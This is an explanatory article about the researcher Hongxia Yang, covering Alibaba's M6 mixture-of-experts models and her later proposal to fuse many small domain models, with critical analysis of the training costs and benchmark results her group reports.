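# Hongxia Yang on decentralized and collaborative development of generative AI

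## From statistics to Alibaba's M6 model, up to 2022

Hongxia Yang (杨红霞) is a statistician and AI researcher who led the team behind M6, a very large model for text and images that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba introduced in 2021. She is now a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), where she argues that many institutions should each train a small model on their own data and then combine the results. The university's *PolyU welcomes AI pioneer who is revolutionising large language models* presents this "model-over-models" approach as an answer to training costs that shut most universities out of the field. With M6, by contrast, one company gathered the data and processors and aimed for the largest model it could train.

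### Career before M6

Yang earned her first degree at Nankai University in China and her doctorate at Duke University in the United States. Duke lists the statistician David Dunson as the advisor for her 2010 thesis, *Nonparametric Bayes Models for High-Dimensional and Sparse Data*. She then worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center and as a principal data scientist at Yahoo. Duke lists her as a senior staff data scientist and director at Alibaba in September 2016.

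Much of Yang's record at Alibaba before M6 concerns the systems behind online shopping, where search and recommendation decide which goods a customer sees. On her own page, she lists a 2020 national research grant for neural networks in e-commerce, and prizes in 2021 and 2022 for a computing platform for graph neural networks, which learn from links such as those between shoppers and the goods they buy.

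### What training involves

A model like M6 is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. The number of parameters measures a model's size but is by itself a poor guide to its ability, which also depends on the data, the design and the amount of computation.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts hidden pieces of a large collection of text or images, and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers, using worked examples or rewards. In 2021 the M6 team mostly did a narrower kind of training called fine-tuning, in which they trained the pre-trained model further on a single task, such as writing product captions. Engineers usually measure the computation used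 in training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, so a hundred processors running for a day use 2,400 GPU-hours.

### The first M6 models

*M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), published in March, described the first versions of the model. M6 stands for "MultiModality-to-MultiModality Multitask Mega-transformer"; a transformer is the standard design for language models, a stack of layers with the same structure. Most earlier work on models that handle both pictures and words had used English, so the team first built a Chinese dataset. It held 292 gigabytes of text, or about 112 billion tokens, and 1.9 terabytes of images, or 60.5 million pictures. The material came from encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites, forums, general web pages and product listings. By comparison, the Chinese Wikipedia, until then a common source, was 1.6 gigabytes.

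The team cut each picture into patches, used an existing image network to convert each patch into a list of numbers, and placed the patches in a row before the words. They then trained the model to fill in masked stretches of text, continue a text, and describe a picture. Two more papers in the same year kept the basic design and raised the parameter count, first to one trillion and then to ten trillion.

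| Version | Published | Parameters | Experts in each layer | Processors | Reported length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-base | March 2021 | 327 million | none (dense) | – | – |
| M6-10B | March 2021 | 10 billion | none (dense) | – | – |
| M6-100B | March 2021 | 100 billion | 1,024 | 128 Nvidia A100 | – |
| M6-T | May 2021 | 1,002.7 billion | 960 | 480 Nvidia V100 | 30,000 steps |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | 10 trillion | 10,240 | 256, then 512 Nvidia V100 | about 10 days, 15,000 steps |

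The tests on practical tasks cover only the two small, dense versions, M6-base and M6-10B. On a sample of 200 questions from a Chinese set about pictures, human judges marked 66.8% of a baseline model's answers correct, compared with 71.0% for M6-base and 74.7% for M6-10B. Judges also scored captions for 100 product images from 0 to 5 on faithfulness to the picture. The average was 2.58 for the baseline, 3.05 for M6-base and 3.50 for M6-10B. These results show gains from pre-training and from size, but the samples were small and some of the data came from Alibaba's own shopping business. For the 100-billion-parameter version, the team reported only training speed and prediction error.

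### How a mixture of experts works

From 100 billion upwards, every M6 model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. A mixture of experts breaks that link. Each layer of a transformer contains a block known as a feed-forward network, and the engineers replace this one block with many parallel copies of the same shape, the experts, each with its own parameters. A small extra network, the router, gives every expert a score for the token at hand. The layer keeps the *k* highest scores, runs only those *k* experts, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores:

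y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) its weight.

If a layer has 100 experts of 10 million parameters each and activates 2 of them per token, it holds 1 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 20 million. With 1,000 experts, the layer holds 10 billion parameters and each token still passes through 20 million, so the arithmetic per token hardly changes. Memory use grows tenfold, and traffic between processors also grows, because the experts sit on different machines and tokens have to be sent to them.

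If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, some processors are overloaded while others sit idle, so engineers cap the number of tokens that an expert may take from each batch. The cap is *k* times the number of tokens, divided by the number of experts, times a margin such as 1.25. With 1,000 tokens in the example above, the cap is 25 tokens per expert. Any token beyond the cap skips that expert.

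In the first paper, Lin and colleagues compared the sparse M6-100B with the dense M6-10B by log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The sparse model reached 2.297, and the dense one reached 2.253 in twice the time. This suggests that ten times the parameters gave roughly the same quality faster. The team pointed out that the dense model had a head start from earlier training on plain text, so even the gain in speed is uncertain.

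Another reason the M6 team rebuilt the technique was that existing software for it ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which many researchers could not get. The team made it work on Nvidia's more common processors.

### One trillion parameters

An Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), with Hongxia Yang as last author, examined in *M6-T* which parts of the design matter. They tested models of about 1.4 billion parameters on captions for shopping images and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words. Other groups had been adding a penalty during training to spread tokens evenly over the experts. In this test the penalty raised perplexity slightly, from 9.72 to 9.97. The number of active experts had a much larger effect, with perplexity falling from 9.72 with one expert to 8.77 with two and 8.28 with four.

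Choosing several experts one after another is slow, so the team proposed "expert prototyping". They divided the experts into groups, each with its own router, and had every router pick one expert at the same time. The model scored 8.73 with two groups and 8.39 with four (lower is better), close to the ordinary method. When the team limited computation to that of a single expert, prototyping with two groups did worse than the ordinary choice of two experts (9.24 against 8.84). At ten billion parameters, under the same limit, the gap closed (5.64 against 5.73).

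The last model was the trillion-parameter one, which converged about five times as fast as a model of equal size without the groups. The team stopped training it at 30,000 steps, citing limited computing resources and unstable hardware, and judged it only by its training curve.

### Ten trillion parameters

A ten-trillion-parameter model does not fit in the memory of 512 graphics processors. The usual solution is to store parameters in the computers' main memory and fetch them when needed, which is very slow. In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this delay with a two-stage method they called "Pseudo-to-Real".

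In the first stage, all 48 layers share one set of parameters. Every token still goes through 48 rounds of calculation, but the machines store only a forty-eighth of the parameters, about 210 billion. These fit on 256 processors without using main memory, and a training step takes 14 seconds. In the second stage, the engineers copy the shared set into each of the 48 layers. The model initially behaves exactly as before, but each layer then changes separately. The full model needs 512 processors and part of the main memory, and a step takes about 180 seconds.

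To decide when to switch, the team suggested untying the layers and training for perhaps half an hour, then going back and training the shared version for the same time, to see which version's error fell faster. They also kept as many layers as possible in the processors' own memory, which cut the time for a step on a 78-billion-parameter model from 89 seconds to 45.

They tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With equal training time, it reached a perplexity of 23.60 on Wikipedia text, against 26.80 for a model whose layers had separate parameters from the start and 56.79 for one whose layers shared parameters throughout. These results support the claim about speed, but they are weaker evidence for the value of size, because a 350-million-parameter M6 trained without the time limit scored 16.59. The larger model needed longer training to reach a similar score, 16.52, and still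 did worse on a summarization test.

The evidence for the ten-trillion-parameter model itself is its log perplexity on the team's own data, which fell much faster than in a three-day run without the sharing stage. The model also needed fewer examples than M6-T to reach the same log perplexity. Lin and colleagues left open whether this would help on actual tasks.

### Why the ten trillion misleads

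Almost all of M6-10T's parameters are in its experts, with 48 layers, 10,240 experts in each layer and about 20 million parameters in each expert. The team sorted the experts of each layer into 80 groups. If each group's router picks one expert, as in most of the M6-T tests, a token uses at most 80 of the 10,240 experts in a layer and about 79 billion parameters in all, less than 1% of the model. GPT-3, the dense language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, applies all of its 175 billion parameters to every token. Each M6-10T expert also learns from only one token in 128 on average.

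The separate layers also had little time to diverge. If the ten days cover both stages, the step times imply that about 11,000 of the 15,000 steps used shared parameters and only about 4,000 came afterwards. By the same calculation, the whole run took roughly 112,000 GPU-hours.

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) estimates that training M6-10T took 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. Its figure for GPT-3 converts to about 3.2 × 10²³, so M6-10T used about a fifty-seventh of GPT-3's training computation despite having 57 times as many parameters. The estimate is rough, since Ding and Xiao give the same number for M6-T while listing its training time as unspecified. Even if it were off by several times, M6-10T would still have had far less training than GPT-3. Ding and Xiao add that the race to build larger models slowed after Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model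 showed that more training data may matter as much as more parameters.

Alibaba's publicity was less careful. Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World's Largest AI Pre-Training Model* repeats the company's claim that M6 used 1% of GPT-3's energy at the same parameter scale. M6's training took so much less computation than GPT-3's actual training that a saving of about this size is mostly to be expected. Developers now often give both total and active parameter counts. When the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released a one-trillion-parameter science model in February 2026, the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) also reported that 8 of its 512 experts, or about 22 billion parameters, are active.

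### Yang's part, and what came after

All three papers list Hongxia Yang last, the usual position for the senior researcher in this field, and mark her as a corresponding author. On the first, she shares that role with Jie Tang of Tsinghua University. Junyang Lin and An Yang are among the equal first authors of all three. This author order is consistent with Dong (2023), *ByteDance hires former Alibaba AI expert to build large AI model*, which calls her the former head of the M6 team. Hong Kong Polytechnic University also credits her with founding Alibaba's foundation model team, but that claim rests on the account of the university, which employs her. Jingren Zhou, who headed a laboratory at Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, was also a leader of the project. He co-authored all three papers and spoke for M6 when the company announced the ten-trillion-parameter version.

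M6 reached customers. Alibaba claimed more than 40 uses and hundreds of millions of calls a day. *Key Technologies and Applications of Extremely Large-Scale Multimodal Pre-Trained Model M6* (Lin, Zhou and Yang, 2022) describes a platform through which others could use the models, though users had to go through Alibaba for access. The M6-10T team had written that they would restrict access to some models to prevent misuse, because filtering could not remove all the hateful or pornographic material from the training data. They also hoped their methods would let researchers with only a few processors train large models, and training with little computing power remained a theme of Yang's later work.

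The M6 team released a smaller general model, OFA, in March 2022. Qwen later became Alibaba's main line of models, and many of the same people built it. An Yang, Li and colleagues' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Junyang Lin, Rui Men, Jianwei Zhang, Peng Wang, Yichang Zhang and Jingren Zhou among its core contributors, all of whom also co-wrote the first M6 paper. Lin became a technical lead of Qwen and, as Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reports, left Alibaba in March 2026. Zhou stayed on as head of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). Hongxia Yang had resigned in September 2022, for personal reasons according to Dong, and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the following year.

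## Why she turned to decentralized development, 2023 to 2024

At ByteDance, as at Alibaba, Yang worked on centralized development, in which one company trains one general model. She led the company's work on large language models in the United States. 网易's *对话杨红霞* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news portal NetEase, reports that she also helped build the team behind Doubao, ByteDance's family of models. Yang later said that the idea of decentralized development, in which many organizations train models and then combine them, came to her at ByteDance in mid-2023.

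In the NetEase interview, she says she changed her mind after two centralized projects, at Alibaba and ByteDance, because she saw that only a few rich companies could develop generative AI. Even in a large company's AI team of two thousand, she says, perhaps a hundred people work on the core model. She adds that generative AI had no equivalent of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the world's computing, to let other institutions build models cheaply, and that the data they would need could not all be brought to one place.

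Her papers from this period mostly concern more efficient models. PolyU's *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* describes LEGO, an image generator that her group built from stackable modules, each working on patches of a picture. This design cut the time to produce an image by 60%. Another system, InfiMM, connected fairly small language models to images. The only listed paper on combining separately trained language models, *Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, dates from October 2024. By then Yang had left ByteDance for Hong Kong, where she joined PolyU in July 2024, according to PolyU's *Powering the last mile of GenAI*. The mid-2023 date therefore depends on her recollection.

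### The argument

Yang's case starts with data missing from the public web, where general models learn most of what they know. Much of the data in fields such as manufacturing and biochemistry "cannot be crawled from the general web", as she puts it in The Star's *AI's new frontier*. Hospitals, factories and banks hold this data and often cannot let it leave their premises. In her view, a model acquires knowledge only in pre-training, while post-training supplies rules for using that knowledge. An institution that wants a model to know its field well must therefore pre-train on its own records. In practice, engineers use continual pre-training, which means they take an existing model and continue the first stage of its training with new material.

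The model can be small because it has to cover only one field, and Yang claims that within that field it can beat a general model hundreds of times its size. If enough institutions build such models, combining them should produce a broad one. A hospital could accept the case for building its own model and keep it without combining it with others. Yang needs the models to be combined because she also wants an alternative way to build general AI.

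### Private data

Developers seem to be running short of public text. According to *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the world's supply is about 300 trillion tokens and is nearly exhausted. ByteDance, which used to rely on data from its own apps, now buys from outside on a large scale and especially seeks private records of how people do their work. In August 2026 it made its AI data group a top-level department. UniPat AI, a Chinese start-up that sells synthetic data and model evaluation, was reportedly about to raise some $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

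This supports Yang on where the valuable data lies, but it weakens the inference that only the owners can train on it, because a centralized developer can buy a good deal of it. In a September 2026 speech reported in 凤凰网's *香港AI专家警告：数据若被几家公司掌握，极其恐怖* (2026), Yang argued that a very rich country or company might concentrate computing power, but that nobody could realistically put all the world's data in one place. She is surely right about *all* the data, but a centralized developer only needs enough from each field. Whether it can get enough will depend on the field. An engineering firm may sell its work logs, whereas a hospital is much less free to sell patient records.

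### What pre-training adds

The claim that knowledge enters only in pre-training is too strong. For a language model, the prediction error that pre-training reduces is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Continual pre-training applies the same formula to new documents. So does ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, except that engineers usually count only the tokens of the answer. Both can change every parameter in the model, so nothing in the mathematics keeps facts out after pre-training. The practical difference is volume. A hospital may hold millions of pages of notes, but its doctors will hardly write more than a few thousand sample answers.

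Experiments partly support Yang. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both facts already stored in the model and facts new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it gave more false answers about other things. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples is therefore a poor way to teach a model new facts, which is close to what Yang says.

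Pre-training is not necessarily the best way. The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question in the institution's own files and adds them to the model's input. The model's parameters do not change. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and questions on subjects such as anatomy and on recent news. Small-scale continual pre-training on raw text about the subject helped somewhat, but retrieval consistently helped more. The models learned new facts better when the training text repeated each one in many different wordings, which an institution's files may not do.

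These runs were small. A hospital with millions of records could teach a model things that no retrieved page contains, such as the usual course of a disease across thousands of patients or the shorthand of a particular ward. Retrieval still has clear advantages for looking up a fact in a document, because staff can correct the document in a minute and see where the answer came from.

Yang's objections to retrieval have shifted. When she joined Hong Kong Polytechnic University, she said that fine-tuning and retrieval both depend on the original model's architecture and hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. But a hospital that continues pre-training an existing model also inherits its architecture. In a March 2025 talk, which a visitor summarized in Quality Alchemist's *PAIR Public Forum for Research and Innovation* (2025), she listed "fundamental challenges" both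 in renting a model over the internet and in pairing an open model with retrieval. In the October 2026 网易 interview, she accepted that retrieval and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) partly make up for the lack of specialist knowledge. She objected instead that closed models raise problems of privacy and control over data, and open ones problems of quality, cost and deployment. This position is stronger because it does not depend on knowledge entering at only one stage.

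Her group uses post-training as well as pre-training for medical work. *InfiMed-ORBIT*, a paper she co-wrote, describes using reinforcement learning against written criteria to train models for open-ended tasks such as medical consultation. The Star mentions the paper in *Hong Kong PolyU’s top AI expert Yang Hongxia eyes ‘last mile’*.

### Small models against very large ones

Yang has claimed that models of 3 to 13 billion parameters can beat one of 1.6 trillion in a specialist field. The results that PolyU publicizes for her group do not test this claim. In those results, a fused model outscored Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-4, but both have about 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of 1.6 trillion, and the 11 benchmarks cover general skills in reasoning, programming, mathematics and following instructions. When she arrived at the university, Yang made a somewhat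 different claim, that small models "once put together" could outperform the most advanced ones in specific domains. Even if a combination of small models did so, that would not show that a single small model could.

The gap a rival has to close may also be smaller than the difference in total parameters. A model with a trillion or more parameters may use only a small part of them on each token, as M6 did.

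The general idea is still plausible for narrow tasks. The Star's February 2025 article quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s claim that smaller models trained on focused data now match or beat larger ones on certain tasks. A more recent example is Xuanyuan 4.5, a financial model from two Hong Kong research institutions and the lender Du Xiaoman. 李 (2026), in *首個自進化金融大模型「玄元4.5」面世*, reports that its performance on core tasks rose by 30%, at a tenth of the cost of a general model, and that late payments fell once the lender used it. These figures come from a product launch, and the 30% is of limited use without the baseline.

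Results in medicine are less encouraging. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. Other teams had built the medical models, mostly by continual pre-training on medical text. When given three worked examples before each question, the medical version did better in 12.1% of the comparisons and worse in 38.2%, and the rest were statistical ties. So continual pre-training on a field's literature can fail to improve a model, or make it worse. Yang has a fair answer to this, because her argument concerns records that the general models have never been trained on. The medical literature was largely public, and the general models had probably been trained on much of it already.

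Another Hong Kong group, the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), started with a large model instead of a small one. It further trained DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on local material. 谢 (2026), in *香港故事丨AI“香港仔”来了*, writes that the center adjusted all of the model's parameters and released the result after little more than a month of work in early 2025. More than 70 government departments now use one of HKGAI's applications. In November 2025 Yang said that open models such as DeepSeek's could be deployed only for "inference", meaning used unchanged to answer questions, but HKGAI had already trained one further. Its experience fits her view that a general model needs local training, but in HKGAI's case the only argument for beginning with a small model is cost.

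By late 2026 general models were proving long-open theorems in mathematics, so difficulty alone no longer rules out using them in a subject. Yang does not deny their progress, and her best reply, in the NetEase interview, is that even the strongest model remains limited in professional work if it lacks the field's data and knowledge. Mathematicians publish their work and can check proofs with software, whereas a factory's fault logs are private and it may take months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Access to data is therefore the main issue, but it is unclear whether a small model trained on those logs would beat a strong open model that could search them. An institution could find out by testing both on the same cases of its own.

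Others were already working on small models when Yang took them up. The World Economic Forum (2024) described Chinese companies as focusing on them, mainly because they respond quickly on phones, robots and other connected devices. Large developers continue to make both large and small models. In DoNews' *姚顺雨团队120分钟 AMA*, the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan models promises a significantly larger next generation along with small versions for consumer hardware. Tencent still develops its small models centrally, and Yang's plan differs in who trains the model and on whose data.

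### The Model-over-Models plan

PolyU's *Exploring Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes dividing the world's knowledge into thousands of domains, training a small language model for each and combining them into one affordable general model. A group could continue pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 to 128 graphics processors. Chen's *South China Morning Post* interview, *PolyU’s top AI scientist Yang Hongxia seeks to revolutionise LLM development*, gives code generation, advanced data analysis and specialized agents as examples of domains. Yang likens the domain models to textbooks because the combined model learns from them instead of from the raw data. She expects new abilities to emerge once there are enough domain models.

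PolyU's *Fusing small domain-specific models into a single powerful one* explains that the plan could use computing centers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang with different, entry-level processors. M6-10T needed 512 processors working in sync on one model, but domain models train separately, so a slow machine in one city does not hold up a fast one in another.

Model-over-Models reduces the computation each participant needs, but it could use more in total than a single centralized run that trains a comparable model. PolyU's figure of 64 to 128 processors doesn't include training time, so it can't be used to calculate total computation. The Star's February 2025 article reports that still smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, take under 6,000 GPU-hours each. Training a thousand of them would take up to 6 million GPU-hours, compared with the 1 to 2 million that PolyU's *Spotlight on Innovation*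 (2026) gives for training a model like her group's fused one from scratch.

The comparison looks better against the largest models. In 2023, US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Engineers usually estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, continuing to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, and a thousand such models would together take about 4% of 10²⁶.

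Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, which helps groups with few processors. But researchers need computing power to find and test those algorithms, so a rich laboratory keeps an advantage even when its final training runs need fairly little computation.

The plan depends on the large developers in another way, because continual pre-training needs an existing model. The four models that Yang's group fused include one from Alibaba and one from Microsoft. The plan decentralizes the specialist part of the work, but the general ability still comes from companies that can afford to train a model from scratch and choose to give it away.

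### Federated learning and training over the internet

Two other techniques also spread training over many places. Federated learning has the same aim of keeping data at home, but all the participants train a single shared model. A coordinator sends the current version to each hospital, which trains it briefly on its own records and returns the changed parameters. The coordinator then averages them:

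w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ,

where wₖ stands for the parameters from hospital k, nₖ for its number of records and n for the total. If one hospital has 30,000 records and another 10,000, their versions count for three quarters and one quarter. The new average goes back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

In Yang's plan, each institution finishes its own model before the models are combined, so the institutions don't need a common schedule. Her group also wants to combine models of different designs and sizes, whereas simple averaging requires models of the same design and size. PolyU contrasts her approach with that of Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose merging method, it says, needs models of the same size and origin. Because the institutions work independently, their models may diverge widely before anyone tries to combine them. Federated learning limits this divergence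 by averaging the models frequently. Under either method, the parameters can retain traces of the records, so keeping the files on site does not by itself guarantee privacy.

Both ideas are represented at the PolyU Academy for Artificial Intelligence, where Hongxia Yang is executive director. In a talk reported by Quality Alchemist (2025), the academy's director, Qiang Yang, also named privacy and the shortage of public data as bottlenecks. One of his solutions was federated transfer learning, which adds pre-training and knowledge transfer between tasks to federated learning.

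Training over the internet addresses a shortage of processors. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. Early in the run, 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe were lending machines to the project. Clark expects such projects to let loose federations compete with companies that own large data centers. The hardware is spread among many contributors, but each project still produces one model with one training plan. Lending processors to INTELLECT-2 would not give a hospital a model trained on its patients' records.

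### Mainframes and personal computers

Yang compares today's large models with IBM's early mainframes, which filled rooms and could be programmed by very few people. In the 网易 interview, she says a phone is a decentralized computer whose owner in effect programs it with every tap and drag. She expects AI to decentralize in the same way, with companies and eventually individuals having their own models. Centralized development would continue, much as national laboratories still run supercomputers.

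She has called both paths correct, and she does not disown M6. She says that if she could go back, she would choose scaling again and pursue it more thoroughly. She thinks her team might have become China's OpenAI with enough resources and resolve. But in the same interview she also calls the move from centralized to decentralized models inevitable, and in her September 2026 speech she predicted that future large models would be a collective intelligence, unlike today's highly centralized ones.

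The history of computing fits the milder view better. Personal computers spread because chips became cheap, and a few large manufacturers made most of those chips, much as a few companies now make the base models that others adapt. People bought the computers for what each could do on its own. The comparison supports the idea that a hospital should have its own model, but not the idea that thousands of such models will combine into a better general one.

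## Combining separately trained models: methods and results, 2024 to 2026

Since October 2024, Yang's group at PolyU has published several methods for combining trained models into one. Some merge the models' parameters directly. Others use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of the rest. The group tested them mostly on models that large companies had released openly. All the scores below, including those for rival methods, come from the group's own tests.

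### Why models are hard to combine

Simple averaging, as in federated learning, requires models of the same shape because it pairs their parameters one by one. For example, half the parameters in a 14-billion-parameter model have no counterpart in a 7-billion-parameter one.

Even models of identical shape may not average well. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so the work that one model does in unit 12 may happen in unit 300 of another that started from different random numbers. If both models began as copies of the same trained model, their units usually still line up, and engineers can merge the changes that each has made since. A standard method, task arithmetic, does this with

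θ_merged = θ_base + λ · Σ τᵢ,

where θ_base stands for the parameters of the shared base model, τᵢ for the changes in specialist model i, and λ for a scaling factor. Another method, TIES, drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts of direction. Suppose three specialists changed a parameter by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The increases outweigh the decrease, so TIES ignores the decrease and averages the other two, giving +0.2.

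Distillation compares outputs instead of parameters, so the models can have different shapes. But their outputs are hard to compare if their vocabularies differ. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and each developer chooses its own tokens. One model may treat "hospital" as a single token while another splits it into "hosp" and "ital". Entry 5,000 may be "hospital" in one vocabulary and a comma in the other, so a program can't compare the models' probabilities entry by entry.

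### The 2024 experiments

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*. For merging, they used two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models built on the same base, one for mathematics and one for code. A search program tried different weights for each block of layers and kept the ones that did best on sample problems.

Neither task arithmetic nor TIES produced a model that matched the better of its two parent models on any of the seven benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the code model scored 68.90 and the mathematics model 45.73, while the merged models scored 50.00 and 45.12. Zhang and colleagues write that merging produced reasoning abilities beyond simple addition, but they marked a result as an improvement even if it beat only one parent.

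For models of different designs, they used distillation, in which a "pivot" model learns from "source" models. They matched the models' vocabularies by counting which tokens often covered the same stretch of text. Some pivots improved greatly. One mathematics model rose from 0 to 47.56 on HumanEval after learning from a 70-billion-parameter code model.

However, the choice of source seemed to matter little. With a 7-billion-parameter code model as the source, the same pivot reached 48.17. In another test, the pivot was a small code model and the sources were four mathematics models, three with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The sources scored from 44.73 to 88.70 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the pivot always scored between 28 and 30. The team concluded that the examples used for fine-tuning often mattered more than the source.

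### InfiFusion

In *InfiFusion*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stopped trying to match tokens. Their pivot was Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The sources were two Alibaba models of the same size, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, and a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

They built on a distance measure from Boizard and colleagues. The pivot and a source both read a question and the start of a sample answer, and each gives probabilities for the next token. The program sorts each list from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between entries of the same rank:

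D = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If the pivot's sorted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the source's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and D is 0.4. Training adjusts the pivot to make D smaller.

Sorting gets around the vocabulary problem by throwing away which token each probability belongs to. If the pivot gives 0.7 to "Paris" and the source gives 0.7 to "Lyon", that pair adds nothing to D, although the models disagree. This part of the training can therefore teach the pivot how confident to be, but not what to answer. The answers themselves come from ordinary fine-tuning on the sample texts, and the full training objective combines the two:

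L = λ · Σ D_s + (1 − λ) · L_fine-tuning,

summed over the sources s, with λ set to 0.5. In the final version, the team compared only the ten highest raw scores behind the probabilities, after rescaling each model's scores to the same average and spread. These two refinements raised the final average from 79.02 to 79.92.

The pivot trained on 144,000 examples of general questions, mathematics and code. Training took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia H800 processors, or 160 GPU-hours. The trained model averaged 79.92 on 11 general benchmarks, up from 75.08 for the original Phi-4. The team also trained three copies of Phi-4, each with one source, and merged them. The merged model averaged 79.96 but took 450 GPU-hours.

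Most of the gain came from the examples. When the team fine-tuned Phi-4 on them without any source models, it scored 77.96 after 145 GPU-hours, so fusion added 1.96 points. The largest part of this gain came from TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, where the score rose from 37.88 to 45.75. PolyU claims on a research page that merging four models boosted reasoning by more than 10%. The closest reported result is a 9.6% rise in the average of the three general reasoning benchmarks, from 78.02 to 85.50, but fine-tuning alone had already reached 85.40.

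Extra source models added little to the pivot model's score. With the Mistral model as its only source, the pivot scored 79.61, higher than with any pair of sources and 0.31 lower than with all three.

### InfiGFusion and InfiFPO

*InfiGFusion* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sorted comparison and adds information about how tokens relate. It records which tokens tend to receive high scores together over the course of an answer and trains the pivot to show a similar pattern.

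*InfiFPO* (Gu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) moved fusion to preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to favor the better one. The method compares the probabilities that models assign to a whole answer, which each model can calculate with its own tokens. Because some models split an answer into more tokens than others, the method divides the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens. For each answer, the pivot model learns from the source model that differs from it most.

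| Method | Sources | Original Phi-4 | Trained without fusion | Trained with fusion | Added by fusion | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiFusion | 3 | 75.08 | 77.96 | 79.92 | 1.96 | 160 |
| InfiGFusion | 3 | 79.54 | 81.36 | 83.85 | 2.49 | 195 |
| InfiFPO | 5 | 79.95 | 82.67 | 83.33 | 0.66 | 58 |

"Trained without fusion" means ordinary fine-tuning in the first two rows and ordinary preference training in the third.

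Scores from different rows are not comparable. The unmodified Phi-4 scored almost five points higher in the InfiFPO tests than in the InfiFusion tests, a difference as large as InfiFusion's whole gain, so the testing conditions had evidently changed. This also helps explain a January 2026 summary in which PolyU says that fusing four models took about 160 GPU-hours and achieved average success rates "in the mid-80% range". The 160 hours are InfiFusion's, but InfiFusion scored 79.92 in its own paper, and 82.20 and 82.38 when the team retrained it on newer data for the later papers. InfiGFusion and InfiFPO have the averages closest to that range, so the summary probably combines one method's GPU-hours with another's score.

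InfiGFusion provides the strongest evidence that fusion can transfer an ability. On multi-step arithmetic problems, Phi-4 scored 64 originally and 62 after plain fine-tuning, while the fused model scored 99.6. The corresponding scores on cause-and-effect questions were 33, 36 and 70. The best source models scored 96.4 and 69.0 on these two tasks, so fusion seems to have transferred existing abilities rather than created new ones. Some of the gain may also come from how the fused model presents its answers. Phi-4's score of 33 on the cause-and-effect questions, which require a yes or no, is worse than guessing, which suggests that the scoring program failed to recognize many of its answers.

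In the InfiFPO tests, each added source model raised the average score, but by less than the one before. The average was 81.54 with one source, 82.20 with two, 82.74 with three, 83.14 with four and 83.33 with five. The method needed at least three sources to score higher than preference training without fusion.

### What the cost claims leave out

PolyU says that InfiFusion can complete training at 0.015% of the cost of traditional centralized methods. That figure is close to 160 GPU-hours divided by the roughly one million that Yan and colleagues estimate for training Phi-4 from scratch. Fine-tuning Phi-4 without fusion also takes about 0.015% of those GPU-hours and delivered about 60% of the gain, so the saving comes from starting with a model that is already trained.

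Yan and colleagues' estimates for training the pivot model and the three source models total about 6.2 million GPU-hours, though the two Qwen models may share some of that training. Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral had paid for this training before they released the models.

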